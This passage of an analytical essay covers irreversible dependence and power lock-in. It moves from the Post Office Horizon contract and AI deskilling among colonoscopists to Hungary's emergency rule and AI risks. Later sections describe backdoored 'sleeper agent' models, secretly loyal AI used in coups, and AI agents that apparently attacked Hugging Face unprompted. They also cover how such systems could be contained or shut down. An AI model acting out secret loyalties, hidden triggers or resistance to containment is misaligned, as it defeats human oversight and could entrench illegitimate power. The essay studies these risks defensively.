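The 2013 plan, which Computer Weekly reported, came six years before the judgment. One former Post Office executive told the inquiry that Horizon was simply old technology by then. Its age has since made it harder to replace. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a legal notice explaining why it had not opened the work to competitors, describes Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated versions of programming languages, and says nobody could "simply hand this system over to another supplier".

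Fujitsu holds much of the knowledge needed to run Horizon. The Post Office had a team of 45 people for Horizon, but they managed Fujitsu's service rather than providing it. The Post Office's *IT services* (2021), the notice for an earlier extension, warned that a new contractor might not receive all of Fujitsu's know-how. The notice also set out a plan to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centres by March 2023, but in 2025 the Post Office was still looking for a supplier to do this.

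The Post Office also had no parallel system to switch to. No product on the market met its needs without a lot of extra development, and NBIT had reached only about five branches by October 2024. By then the project's budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and government reviewers had rated it "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The Post Office's former chairman and its chief financial officer told the inquiry that the project lacked governance. Brocklesby blamed the board's inexperience, since none of its members had an IT background. He thought such boards demand near-perfection from a pilot, even though a pilot is meant to expose faults. However, he was defending his own project, and this board had good reason to be nervous about releasing software with known faults.

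Each extension looked cheap next to a replacement. The latest costs about £41 million a year, so NBIT's £1.1 billion would have paid for nearly 27 years of extensions. That comparison leaves out the harm Horizon was still causing and the cost of keeping old equipment working. But a manager who has to find the money this year will usually choose the extension.

The delays also became a reason to extend the contract again. In its March 2025 notice, the Post Office argued that when NBIT's problems became apparent in October 2023, it was already too late to have any other system ready by the end of the contract. UK procurement law allows such extensions on technical or economic grounds if each adds no more than half of the original contract's value. Because this limit applies to each extension separately, it does not prevent a long series of small ones. The extensions of 2021 and 2025 added 5%,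 7% and 5%, but the contract's total value has risen from about £847 million to £2.48 billion, partly through inflation and earlier changes.

### Where the replacement stands in 2026

In May 2026 the Post Office chose Accenture, a consultancy, to take over Horizon from Fujitsu and build the central part of its successor. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, the handover includes Fujitsu's knowledge, ways of working and key people. OneView Commerce will supply the new tills. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported at the end of June that OneView's contract was still unsigned. OneView Commerce (2026) announced the signing of the £141 million contract on 24 August.

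None of this has yet removed Horizon from the branches. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office promises a phased introduction but says the timetable is still being worked out. Fujitsu's contract runs to March 2027, and the Post Office has warned it may need another 6 to 12 months. Its interim technology chief, Paul Anastassi, hopes to remove every trace of Horizon before 2030, according to Slashdot's *After 16 Years, 'Interim' CTO Finally Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon*. Fujitsu manages only half of the platform's more than 80 components, so ending its role will not be enough to remove Horizon.

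Horizon is therefore costly to undo, but not irreversible. The Post Office still has money, a government behind it and suppliers willing to do the work. Much of its progress also came from people outside the system. Sub-postmasters organised and sued, journalists kept reporting, and a court examined the software independently. If all of them had relied on Horizon for their evidence, the faults might never have come out.

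### What happened when colonoscopists worked without AI

Horizon took over bookkeeping, but AI can also take over the judgement people need to notice its mistakes or manage without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* gives early evidence that such judgement may weaken with disuse, in this case among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

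At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That is about 60 fewer patients with an adenoma found per 1,000 examined without AI (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

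The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The fall also remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. One plausible explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully when there were none.

But the study did not randomly choose which doctors became used to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted examinations, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but lower than at the same centres before AI arrived. If AI helps doctors, the assisted rate should exceed the old one. The shortfall suggests that workload or a difference in the patients explains part of the fall in the unassisted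 rate, though doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with AI.

A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then have both groups work unaided. It should also check whether the loss of skill disappears after a few weeks of practice. If it does, hospitals can fix the problem with training. Trainees who learn only with AI are a more serious concern, because they would have no earlier skill to regain.

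### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from single skills to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning to seize power. The argument has four steps.

1. *Institutions serve people partly because they need them.* Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Laws and elections also protect people's interests, but they work better when those in charge cannot manage without the public.

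2. *AI reduces that need.* If AI does a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that does not. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Each replacement can be a sensible decision for whoever makes it.

3. *The means of correction weaken.* A strike has little force if nobody needs the strikers' work. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but only if the government relies on soldiers. People may keep the vote while losing much of what made politicians take voters seriously between elections.

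4. *The losses reinforce one another.* Companies that depend little on people can use their wealth to influence laws. Governments that depend on those companies for revenue have less reason to resist. AI-produced media may make the change seem normal. In the end, people might be unable to recover their influence, even if most of them wanted to.

To see how the third step works, imagine a government that raises 60% of its revenue from workers and 40% from companies that run on AI. A general strike would put most of its income at risk. If the workers' share fell to 10%, the government could ignore the same strike for months.

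Gradual disempowerment would be a different kind of entrenchment from Horizon. The Post Office still needed its sub-postmasters, and they could take it to a court that did not run on Horizon. In a gradually disempowered society, workplaces, courts and newspapers might all depend on similar AI systems, and nobody would have strong leverage over any of them.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

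Citizens do not have to be useful to have power. Pensioners vote, and politicians court them. Norway is still a democracy even though it earns a great deal from oil and gas, which it could sell without most of its citizens' labour, so step three is not inevitable. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its police, army and ministries. Many other oil states are much less accountable to their people. Strong institutions may protect a country, but nobody has tested them in a country that hardly needed its people.

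A second objection is that people would have AI on their side too. If each person had an AI adviser that was loyal to them and not to the company that supplied it, it could warn of the danger and help people organise. But a warning does not remove the pressure in step two, because every company may know that replacing staff is bad for society and still fear going bankrupt if it alone stops.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case for resilience appeared earlier, expect AI to spread slowly and people to move into jobs supervising it. If so, institutions would still need people, and society would have decades to adapt. This may well be the most likely outcome. But supervisors need enough skill to recognise a bad decision, and the Polish doctors may have been losing that kind of skill. Slow change also helps only if somebody uses the time, and the Post Office had been trying to leave Fujitsu since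 2013.

The argument also depends on a long chain of social predictions, with little direct evidence for the later steps. It describes a plausible route to lock-in but provides no good way to estimate how likely it is. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure AI's share of economic, cultural and political activity, so people can see whether the change is happening.

### Why slow entrenchment raises no alarm

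The response cycle starts when somebody detects an incident. Slow dependence gives them no incident to detect, because the system works much the same from one day to the next. The harms may also look like unrelated personal problems. Each sub-postmaster saw that the accounts of one branch did not balance, and only someone comparing many branches could see that the software was the common cause.

An alarm can also miss a slow decline if it only compares each year with the one before. Suppose a hospital investigates when its doctors' unaided detection rate falls by 10% or more within a year. If the rate falls by 3% every year, it will be about 26% lower after ten years without ever setting off the alarm. If the hospital instead compared each result with the rate in the year before it adopted AI, the alarm would go off in the fourth year, while most of the doctors who had learned without AI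 were still there to teach the others.

Some researchers want to set such limits for society as a whole. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) proposes "Silicon Boundaries", points beyond which AI damages the trust, health or institutions that a society needs to function. The group expects better regulation or stronger institutions to push these boundaries further away, and weaker ones to bring them closer. That is probably true, but it makes the boundaries hard to use as a warning, since a society could cross one without using any more AI. The group plans to develop indicators over a three-year programme, but until then a simple measure, such as unaided performance against a fixed starting point, is more practical.

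Even with a clear alarm, no one would know what emergency to declare. An emergency gives officials extra powers until the danger passes, but dependence does not end on its own, and removing it may take ten years of ordinary spending on training and spare systems. A government spokesperson told The London Economic that the continued use of Horizon reflected past under-investment, which "can't be rectified overnight".

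### Keeping a switch-off possible

*Manual drills* maintain skills and show how much they have declined. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that autopilots were weakening their skills. A hospital could similarly do one colonoscopy in five without AI. But if the gap of about 3 percentage points between aided and unaided examinations in Poland is real, the hospital would miss adenomas in about six more patients per 1,000 than if it always used AI. Practising on recorded or simulated examinations might avoid this, if the skill carried over to real patients.

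Parallel systems give people something to switch to. Britain's Police National Computer, a criminal records database that dates from 1974, now has a successor running beside it. According to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*, the government will switch off the old database only after police forces confirm they can do without it. This is a safer way to leave an old system than the Post Office has had, but it has been slow. The government meant to finish by 2020 and now expects to do so in late 2027 or early 2028. It is paying for both systems in the meantime.

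A second AI system is a poor substitute if it runs on the same model or the same cloud service, just as 150 connected copies did not protect Maersk's directory. For some purposes, a much simpler backup would do. An independent log of cash transactions could have shown a sub-postmaster, and later a court, that Horizon was wrong, even though it could not have run a post office.

*Limits on dependence* work best when they are set before an organisation needs them. A buyer can insist at the start on access to the code, documentation that another supplier could use, and a rehearsed handover. The Post Office added a process for obtaining specified Fujitsu intellectual property in 2021, when the contract was 22 years old. A procurement law could also count all of a contract's extensions together, so that repeated extensions would eventually force the buyer to decide whether to leave.

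An organisation that limits its dependence on AI may lose business to rivals that do not. This is the pressure in Kulveit and colleagues' second step. Regulators can ease it by setting the same rule for everyone, as they do when they require all banks to hold capital. A rule for AI might require every hospital and power company to run without AI for a day each year and report what failed. Managers would then know what to repair while they could still turn the AI back on.

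## Emergency powers and entrenched rulers: how often power is recovered, and what AI could change

The Post Office wanted to replace Horizon but kept using it, whereas a ruler with emergency powers often wants to keep them and can use them against anyone who objects. Even so, Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026, after it had been able to rule by decree for most of the time since 2020. Its successor has since dismantled much of his system. Countries have reversed about half of all turns towards autocracy since 1900. AI could make such reversals less likely if rulers no longer needed the people who have so far been able to refuse to cooperate.

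### Six years of emergency in Hungary

Under Hungary's constitution, a "state of danger" lets the government issue decrees that override Acts of Parliament. Orbán first declared one in March 2020 because of COVID-19, let it lapse that summer and declared another in the autumn. In May 2022 parliament added war in a neighbouring country to the permitted grounds, and the government immediately declared a new state of danger over Ukraine. It then issued more than 170 decrees linked to the war, according to local media cited in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026).

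Many decrees had little to do with the war. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* lists one that stopped banks from removing cash machines and another that gave the justice minister access to the files of a criminal investigation. The Constitutional Court did little to restrain the government. In 2025 it dealt with 24 challenges to emergency measures, rejecting nine on formal grounds and dropping the other 15 because the disputed rule was no longer in force. A government can escape review for years if it keeps replacing its decrees before the court rules on them.

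Parliament had to authorise these powers, but that made little difference in practice because the government controlled two-thirds of the seats, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out in February 2026 (cited in Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). The same majority turned most of the emergency measures into ordinary law, so they would stay in force after the emergency ended.

### The election of April 2026

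Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) describes Orbán's system as the most entrenched in the European Union. According to an estimate in ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, his party, Fidesz, had direct or indirect influence over about 80% of the media market. Yet in the election on 12 April 2026, turnout was 79%, and the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 parliamentary seats. Fidesz won 52, and Orbán conceded.

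The size of the victory mattered because amending the constitution takes 133 votes. Hungary's electoral system gives the winner a large bonus (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, much as Fidesz had won 68% of the seats with 54% in 2022. A proportional system would have given Tisza about 107 seats, enough to govern but too few to amend the constitution, and Orbán's appointees could have obstructed it for years. Poland's new government was in roughly that position after 2023, when it lacked the votes to override a hostile president's vetoes.

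Fidesz wrote those electoral rules itself in 2011. They helped it stay in power as long as it came first, and then gave its opponents the means to dismantle its system. This outcome was lucky and unplanned, like the power cut that saved Maersk's directory.

Outside pressure may have helped too. The European Union had frozen billions of euros in funding for Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, argues that Orbán's system collapsed because that money stopped in 2022, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*. The order of events is consistent with her claim, but Orbán lost nearly four years after the money stopped, and voters had many other reasons to want change.

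### What the new government has and has not undone

The emergency was the easiest part to undo. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May, and his government let the state of danger expire on 13 May. But parliament passed a law to keep some of the measures introduced by decree, including caps on fuel prices and on the profit margins of certain products, according to Europa Press' *Hungría levanta el estado de emergencia vigente desde la crisis del coronavirus*. A separate "crisis situation caused by mass immigration", which Hungary had declared in 2016, was due to continue until at least September.

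Orbán's appointees were harder to remove because many had terms that outlasted his government. President Tamás Sulyok refused to resign, so in July parliament amended the constitution to end his term. He signed the amendment on the last permitted day but protested that it trampled on the rule of law (Spike, 2026, *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*). It also set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them on 1 September, and restored powers the court had lost under Orbán.

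By November the government had changed more than 100 laws. It had reorganised public broadcasting, joined the EU's anti-fraud prosecution service and abolished an office that investigated people suspected of serving foreign interests. It had also dissolved 16 foundations and taken back public assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints. Three former ministers were in custody when parliament elected a new prosecutor general on 3 November, according to Boursorama's *La Hongrie élit un nouveau procureur général après la chute d'Orban* (2026).

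Other parts of the system remain. A foundation that Orbán's associates set up in 2018 still owns hundreds of media outlets. In late November the EU's justice commissioner said Hungary still had weak oversight of secret surveillance and no transparent way of assigning cases to judges or state advertising to media companies. Laws that hamper civil society groups were still in force in July. Trust will also take time to rebuild. In the Commission's 2026 survey, 31% of the public rated the courts' independence as good, down from 43% in 2022.

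Some losses cannot be repaired. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had violated freedom of expression by refusing to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government. By then the station had been off the airwaves for five years, including the entire 2022 election campaign.

### Using Orbán's methods to undo his system

Magyar has the same two-thirds majority that Orbán used, and some of his methods look similar. In June parliament raised the number of laws it can pass by "urgent" procedure from six to 15 every half-year. Amnesty International criticised the July amendment because the public had only five days to comment on it. The amendment also limits members of parliament to three terms. Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026) reports that Kinga Gál, of Fidesz, objects that this limit applies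 retroactively to opposition politicians. Fidesz has an obvious interest in making this objection, but an opposition is a weaker check on any government if its experienced politicians cannot run.

The case for acting anyway is that officials chosen by Orbán could otherwise have kept a veto after voters had rejected him. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls removing them "perilous but necessary". The new president, András Baka, holds office because a constitutional change cut short his predecessor's term. Orbán's government had earlier used constitutional changes to cut short Baka's own term as head of Hungary's Supreme Court, and in 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated his rights.

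The Center for American Progress' *Hungary After Orbán* (2026) proposes judging the new government by whether it builds a system that "no leader can capture again". Some signs are encouraging. The amendment reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change, making it easier for a future government to undo Magyar's work, and the term limit will eventually apply to his own party too. But a better test will be how Magyar responds when a court or prosecutor blocks something he badly wants.

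### When recovery came only from outside

In 1933, Adolf Hitler's government used an emergency to abolish competitive elections in Germany. On 28 February, the day after a fire gutted the parliament building in Berlin, President Paul von Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree at the government's request. It suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press "until further notice", and the police used it to arrest Communists and other opponents. Within five months the Nazis were the only legal party.

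Germans never got the chance to vote Hitler out, and the attempts to kill him failed. His rule ended when foreign armies occupied the country in 1945. Only western Germany then became a democracy, while the east remained a dictatorship until 1989. Defeat by a foreign power can therefore remove an entrenched ruler, but this requires a foreign power that the ruler does not control, and what follows depends on who wins.

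### How often countries recover

States of emergency are associated with a higher risk of democratic decline. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared how often democracy eroded with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. In the version published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021, erosion was 75% more likely under an emergency. The first draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the exact figure seems to depend on the analysis.

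If 4 in 100 democracies started to erode in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would mean 7 in 100 in a year of emergency. Emergencies may not cause all of the extra erosion, because they may be partly a symptom of a democracy's troubles even if they also make them worse. A war can lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and a leader who already plans to seize power has a good reason to declare one.

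Countries often reverse declines in democracy. In the working paper *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used ratings of countries' democracy since 1900 to identify periods of substantial decline. They found that 48% of these led closely into a linked period of improvement, which they later named a "U-turn". The published article of 2025, with data up to 2023, found U-turns in 102 of 198 declines (52%), and in 73% of those over the last 30 years. In about 90% of the U-turns, or roughly 92 of the 198 declines (46%), the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

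The other declines were not all permanent. A country that became a democracy after 40 years of dictatorship would not count as a U-turn, because the improvement came too long after the decline. Some recent declines were also still under way in 2023. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate directly how often autocracy lasts indefinitely. V-Dem, the Swedish research institute that produces the ratings, reports that 46% of declines that began in democracies led to a U-turn after democracy had already broken down. This took no more than five years on average.

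Among countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back after 1994, nearly 90% failed to sustain their regained level of democracy for even five years. This is compatible with the 90% success rate that Nord and colleagues found, which measures how far democracy had recovered by the end of the U-turn, not what happened afterwards. Even a small decline would count as a failure to sustain the regained level. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat Magyar's first six months as the final outcome.

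Autocracies are not especially durable either. Chong and Gradstein studied 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* and found that autocracies' apparent tendency to outlast democracies largely disappears after accounting for "historical composition", presumably the mix of regimes that existed in different periods. However, rulers in all those countries needed many people to carry out their orders.

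### How AI could replace people who refuse orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could end this dependence. They warn that a small group, or even one person, could deliberately seize power, whereas gradual disempowerment needs no plotter. Their argument is about future AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

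A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to keep the ministries running and engineers to keep television on the air. Any of them might refuse, warn the opposition or deliberately do the job badly. If AI systems could do this work, governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt them even with nobody planning a coup, such as saving money, sparing soldiers' lives and keeping up with rival states.

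The danger would then depend on whom the systems obeyed. Many armies expect soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a military AI built only to follow the chain of command would do whatever the person at the top wanted. Davidson and colleagues call such a system "singularly loyal".

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone with enough control over training at an AI company might create a model that behaves normally in every test but serves that person when the opportunity arises. If the model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought its AI from the company could end up with systems that were secretly loyal to that person.

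A third danger is exclusive access, where a company or government develops a model far more capable than anyone else's and keeps it for internal use. The few people in charge of it could have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and hackers, while their opponents would have nothing comparable.

People with these advantages could take over an existing army through its AI systems or build an armed force of their own. An elected leader could also use loyal AI to remove legal checks one at a time, as Orbán did with human help.

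Copying makes the difference between people and AI larger than it first appears, because copies of one model will probably all make the same choice. Suppose that a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model hold those posts instead, and the model also has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is close to 90%. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent either, but they are more likely to disagree than identical copies are.

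Using copies of one model can also protect a democracy, because if the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, all 20 copies will refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI to reject attempts to seize power, test it for secret loyalties and give several independent institutions access to powerful systems. Laws on emergency powers could require these safeguards for any AI that a government uses in a crisis.

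### What AI might have changed in Hungary

People inside Hungary's institutions sometimes resisted. In February 2026 the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, challenged a decree ordering courts to drop cases about a tax, the solidarity levy. The Constitutional Court annulled that part of the decree on 6 May, after the election but before Magyar took office. A government whose AI systems assigned cases and processed judgments might have been able to enforce the decree without any judge's help.

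AI could also give a ruler better information. Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) describes a government in its own information bubble. Subordinates often tell powerful people what they want to hear, and controlled media make it harder to learn what voters think. An AI system that monitored public opinion and reported it accurately might have warned Orbán early enough for him to change course. In a more repressive country, a ruler might use the same warning to arrest the opposition. But a ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news might choose an AI system that flatters him.

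Orbán's decision to concede is perhaps what AI would have changed least. He might have accepted defeat because he thought resistance was wrong, or because he doubted that police and officials would support it. AI would affect only the second reason.

### Why an AI coup might fail

Courts, opposition parties and other countries could also use AI to detect a plot, defend their networks and organise resistance. Davidson and colleagues worry most about cases where one group has a large lead. Open models are now a few months behind closed ones, which would probably not give anyone such a lead unless AI began to improve very quickly.

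Physical force also takes time to build. Drones need factories, fuel and repairs, and the people who supply them could notice a plot or go on strike. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup may not need to defeat the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the military stayed out of the way, so a small number of disloyal AI systems could be enough. This argument is persuasive for a country whose army already relies heavily on AI, but much less so for one whose army uses it mainly for paperwork.

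A would-be dictator also has to control the AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, and a plotter's agents might be equally unreliable. They might expose the plot by accident or refuse orders at a crucial moment. Unreliable AI is therefore an obstacle to a coup, but it could also leave nobody in control.

### How a ruler's goals could outlast the ruler

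Death eventually ends even a successful dictator's rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, would remove this limit. The paper claims that it would be technically feasible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. It does not claim that anyone will do so, and the goals could be good or bad.

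1. *Record the goals in detail.* A constitution is short, and later generations can reinterpret it. An AI system could hold a much fuller record of what its founders wanted, and could answer questions about cases they never discussed.

2. *Keep exact copies.* Books decay and memories change, but a digital file can be copied perfectly and stored in many places. If one copy is damaged, the others can repair it.

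3. *Avoid a succession.* A dictator's heir may have different ideas, and rivals often fight over who the heir should be. When a computer wears out, its replacement can run the same AI with the same goals.

4. *Correct any drift.* AI systems that learn from experience might gradually change their aims. The institution could restart a stored original, have it examine the current systems, and retrain or replace any that had strayed.

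5. *Let AI enforce the rules.* If loyal AI runs the economy, the police and the army, the institution does not need human supporters who might lose faith in it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose that each copy of a single digit in a file has a 1% chance of being wrong by the end of a year. Once a year, the computer compares the copies and restores the version that most of them share. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year. If *p* is the chance that one copy fails, the chance of this is

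3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

or about 0.03% when *p* is 1%.

| Number of copies | Chance of an error each year | Chance of no error in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

A few more copies would keep the digit safe for far longer. But the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and Maersk's 150 domain controllers did not. Error correction also preserves whatever the founders stored, including their mistakes. And protecting a file is much easier than making sure an AI system acts on it as intended.

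### Whether anything could make a regime permanent

Finnveden and colleagues accept that rival states could overthrow a locked-in regime, as they overthrew Hitler's. Their most confident claim is about an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and to arm against any challenger, so that no outside enemy would be strong enough to remove it. This is demanding, because states that disagree about far smaller matters would have to give up their power permanently. One country might instead get so far ahead that it could impose the arrangement, but then the argument again depends on whether such a lead is possible.

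Internal drift is harder to dismiss than the fourth step suggests. If the institution restarts its original AI after 500 years to ask whether a new technology fits the founders' goals, someone has to brief the AI on everything that has happened since, and a slanted briefing could produce a slanted answer. The institution could brief several copies of the original separately and compare their answers. That would make manipulation harder, but the founders' goals may still not clearly settle a question the founders never imagined.

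The institution could defend itself against human or AI saboteurs in ways that no secret police ever could. Before trusting an AI worker, it could copy the worker and test thousands of times how the copy behaved when offered a chance to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues think that such systems could prevent rebellion from within. However, if nearly all the workers came from the same model, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. Using different models would reduce that risk but create more opportunities for disagreement.

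A simpler reason for doubt is that no regime that claimed to be permanent has yet proved to be. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell for identifiable reasons, such as leaders dying, supporters deserting or enemies invading, and that AGI could remove each of these causes. This answers much of the objection, but the list comes from regimes run by people, and one run by AI might fail in ways nobody has seen.

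A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving for about 34 years. To have at least an even chance of surviving for a million years, its annual risk would have to be no more than about 0.7 in a million. Nobody could confirm a risk that low by watching the regime, because even with an annual risk of one in a thousand, far too high for it to be likely to last a million years, it would have a 95% chance of surviving its first 50.

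Claims about millions of years are therefore speculative, but a ruler can do irreversible harm in far less time. If an AI-run dictatorship collapsed after 200 years, everyone alive when it began would have lived out their lives unable to end it, so for them it would have been irreversible in the strict sense. That concern needs only a much weaker version of the lock-in argument.

### The premises that remain untested

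No army or national government runs without people, so nobody knows whether AI could replace enough of them to make refusal ineffective. Replacing most soldiers might not be enough if the remaining few controlled fuel or communications. Officials might also stop installing such systems once they realised what was happening.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which is some evidence that a secret loyalty could also survive some attempts to remove it. But the hidden instruction was simple and had a known trigger, while serving a particular person's political interests would require much more judgement. Researchers have not shown that such a loyalty could survive years of use and pass undetected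 into later models.

The lock-in argument also assumes that people can give AGI a lasting goal and that it will still follow that goal as it learns and the world changes. Engineers know how to store information reliably, but not how to ensure that an AI stays obedient for centuries. Even a successful 20-year trial would be weak evidence of how the AI would behave after 200 years, particularly if it became much more capable in the meantime.

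Before governments give AI systems any authority over weapons or police, they could run a realistic exercise in which a simulated president orders a system to ignore a court or detain the opposition, and see whether it obeys. Independent testers should repeat the exercise with orders that look lawful on paper, since Orbán's decrees usually did.

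## AI systems operating beyond human control: response plans and their limits

A ruler who governs through AI still controls it, so opponents may be able to remove the ruler through an election or a war. If AI systems escaped everyone's control, people would have to stop the systems directly. Nobody has yet had to do this with a system that had spread beyond its developer. The agents behind the July 2026 breach ran on OpenAI's own computers. The available evidence consists of a few published response plans, some tabletop exercises and a long debate about whether any plan could work.

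The plans are fairly convincing for accidents and for systems that people catch early. Researchers have found no reliable response to a capable system that has already spread around the world. Gruetzemacher therefore mainly proposes preparing so that no system can reach that position. Others argue that people would get only one chance to find out whether the preparations were good enough.

### Accidents and adversaries

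In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research describes reviewing 130 works on loss of control and extracting 12 concrete scenarios from them. Some definitions of loss of control cover failures that already happen in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced AI. Gruetzemacher plans responses only for catastrophes that are "extremely costly" to reverse, and sorts these by whether an AI system is deliberately resisting.

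In an *accidental* loss of control, no system is trying to escape. Suppose AI systems trade electricity for several companies. One buys because the price is rising, which pushes the price up further, and the others buy too. Within seconds, power stations receive contradictory orders, and part of the grid shuts down before anyone understands why. Every system was doing its job, and the trouble stops once somebody disconnects them from one another.

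In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system works against people's attempts to control it. Cutting one connection may not be enough, because the system can adapt to what responders do.

Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers* for accidents. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. In each case, the breaker trips automatically at a threshold engineers set in advance, and people can reset it quickly. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

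He recommends *escalation* against adversaries, a series of increasingly severe measures modelled on the escalation ladders that Cold War strategists drew up for nuclear crises. Each successive step needs approval from more senior officials, who keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Engineers could install many circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but escalation needs legal powers on the scale of those used for national security, which are much harder to obtain.

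Responders may not know whether they face an accident or an attack. Gruetzemacher accepts that accidental interactions between deeply embedded AI systems could look like an attack, and that his framework does not explain how to tell the difference. A quick reset is the right response to an accident but could be disastrous against an adversary. Keeping everything disconnected until investigators had ruled out an adversary would be more cautious, but a false alarm could then close a stock exchange for weeks.

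### Three classes of response

An AI system operating worldwide needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher lists these roughly in order of how much people would suffer from losing them, and groups containment measures into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic switch-offs, human checkpoints |
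| 1 | Parts of critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, closing groups of data centres | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Timing affects which class of response is enough. A capable system that has just broken free may still depend on a few computers that responders can identify, so a limited measure could stop it. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much stronger regulation, only the developer is likely to act early enough to keep an adversarial incident within Class 0. Governments would then become involved after the easiest opportunity to stop the system had passed.

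His rule is that responders should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures themselves would do. In practice officials would also be unsure whether the alarm was genuine and whether a shutdown would work. Let *C* be the harm a shutdown would cause, *L* the harm the AI would do if nobody stopped it, *e* the chance that a shutdown works, and *p* the chance that the alarm is genuine. A shutdown does more good than harm on average if

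*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that switching off the power would kill 50 million people, that the AI would otherwise kill a billion, and that a shutdown has a 50% chance of working. Officials should then switch off the power if they think the alarm is at least 10% likely to be genuine. If a shutdown had only a 10% chance of working, they would need to be at least 50% sure.

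At the 10% threshold, nine out of ten such shutdowns would be responses to false alarms, and each would still kill 50 million people. It is hard to imagine a president giving that order. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before any Class 2 measure, but he concedes that responders may not get it quickly. If they wait for it, the shutdown may no longer work. Preparation would ease this conflict. If stored food and protected hospitals cut the deaths from a shutdown to 10 million, the threshold in the first example would drop from 10% to 2%.

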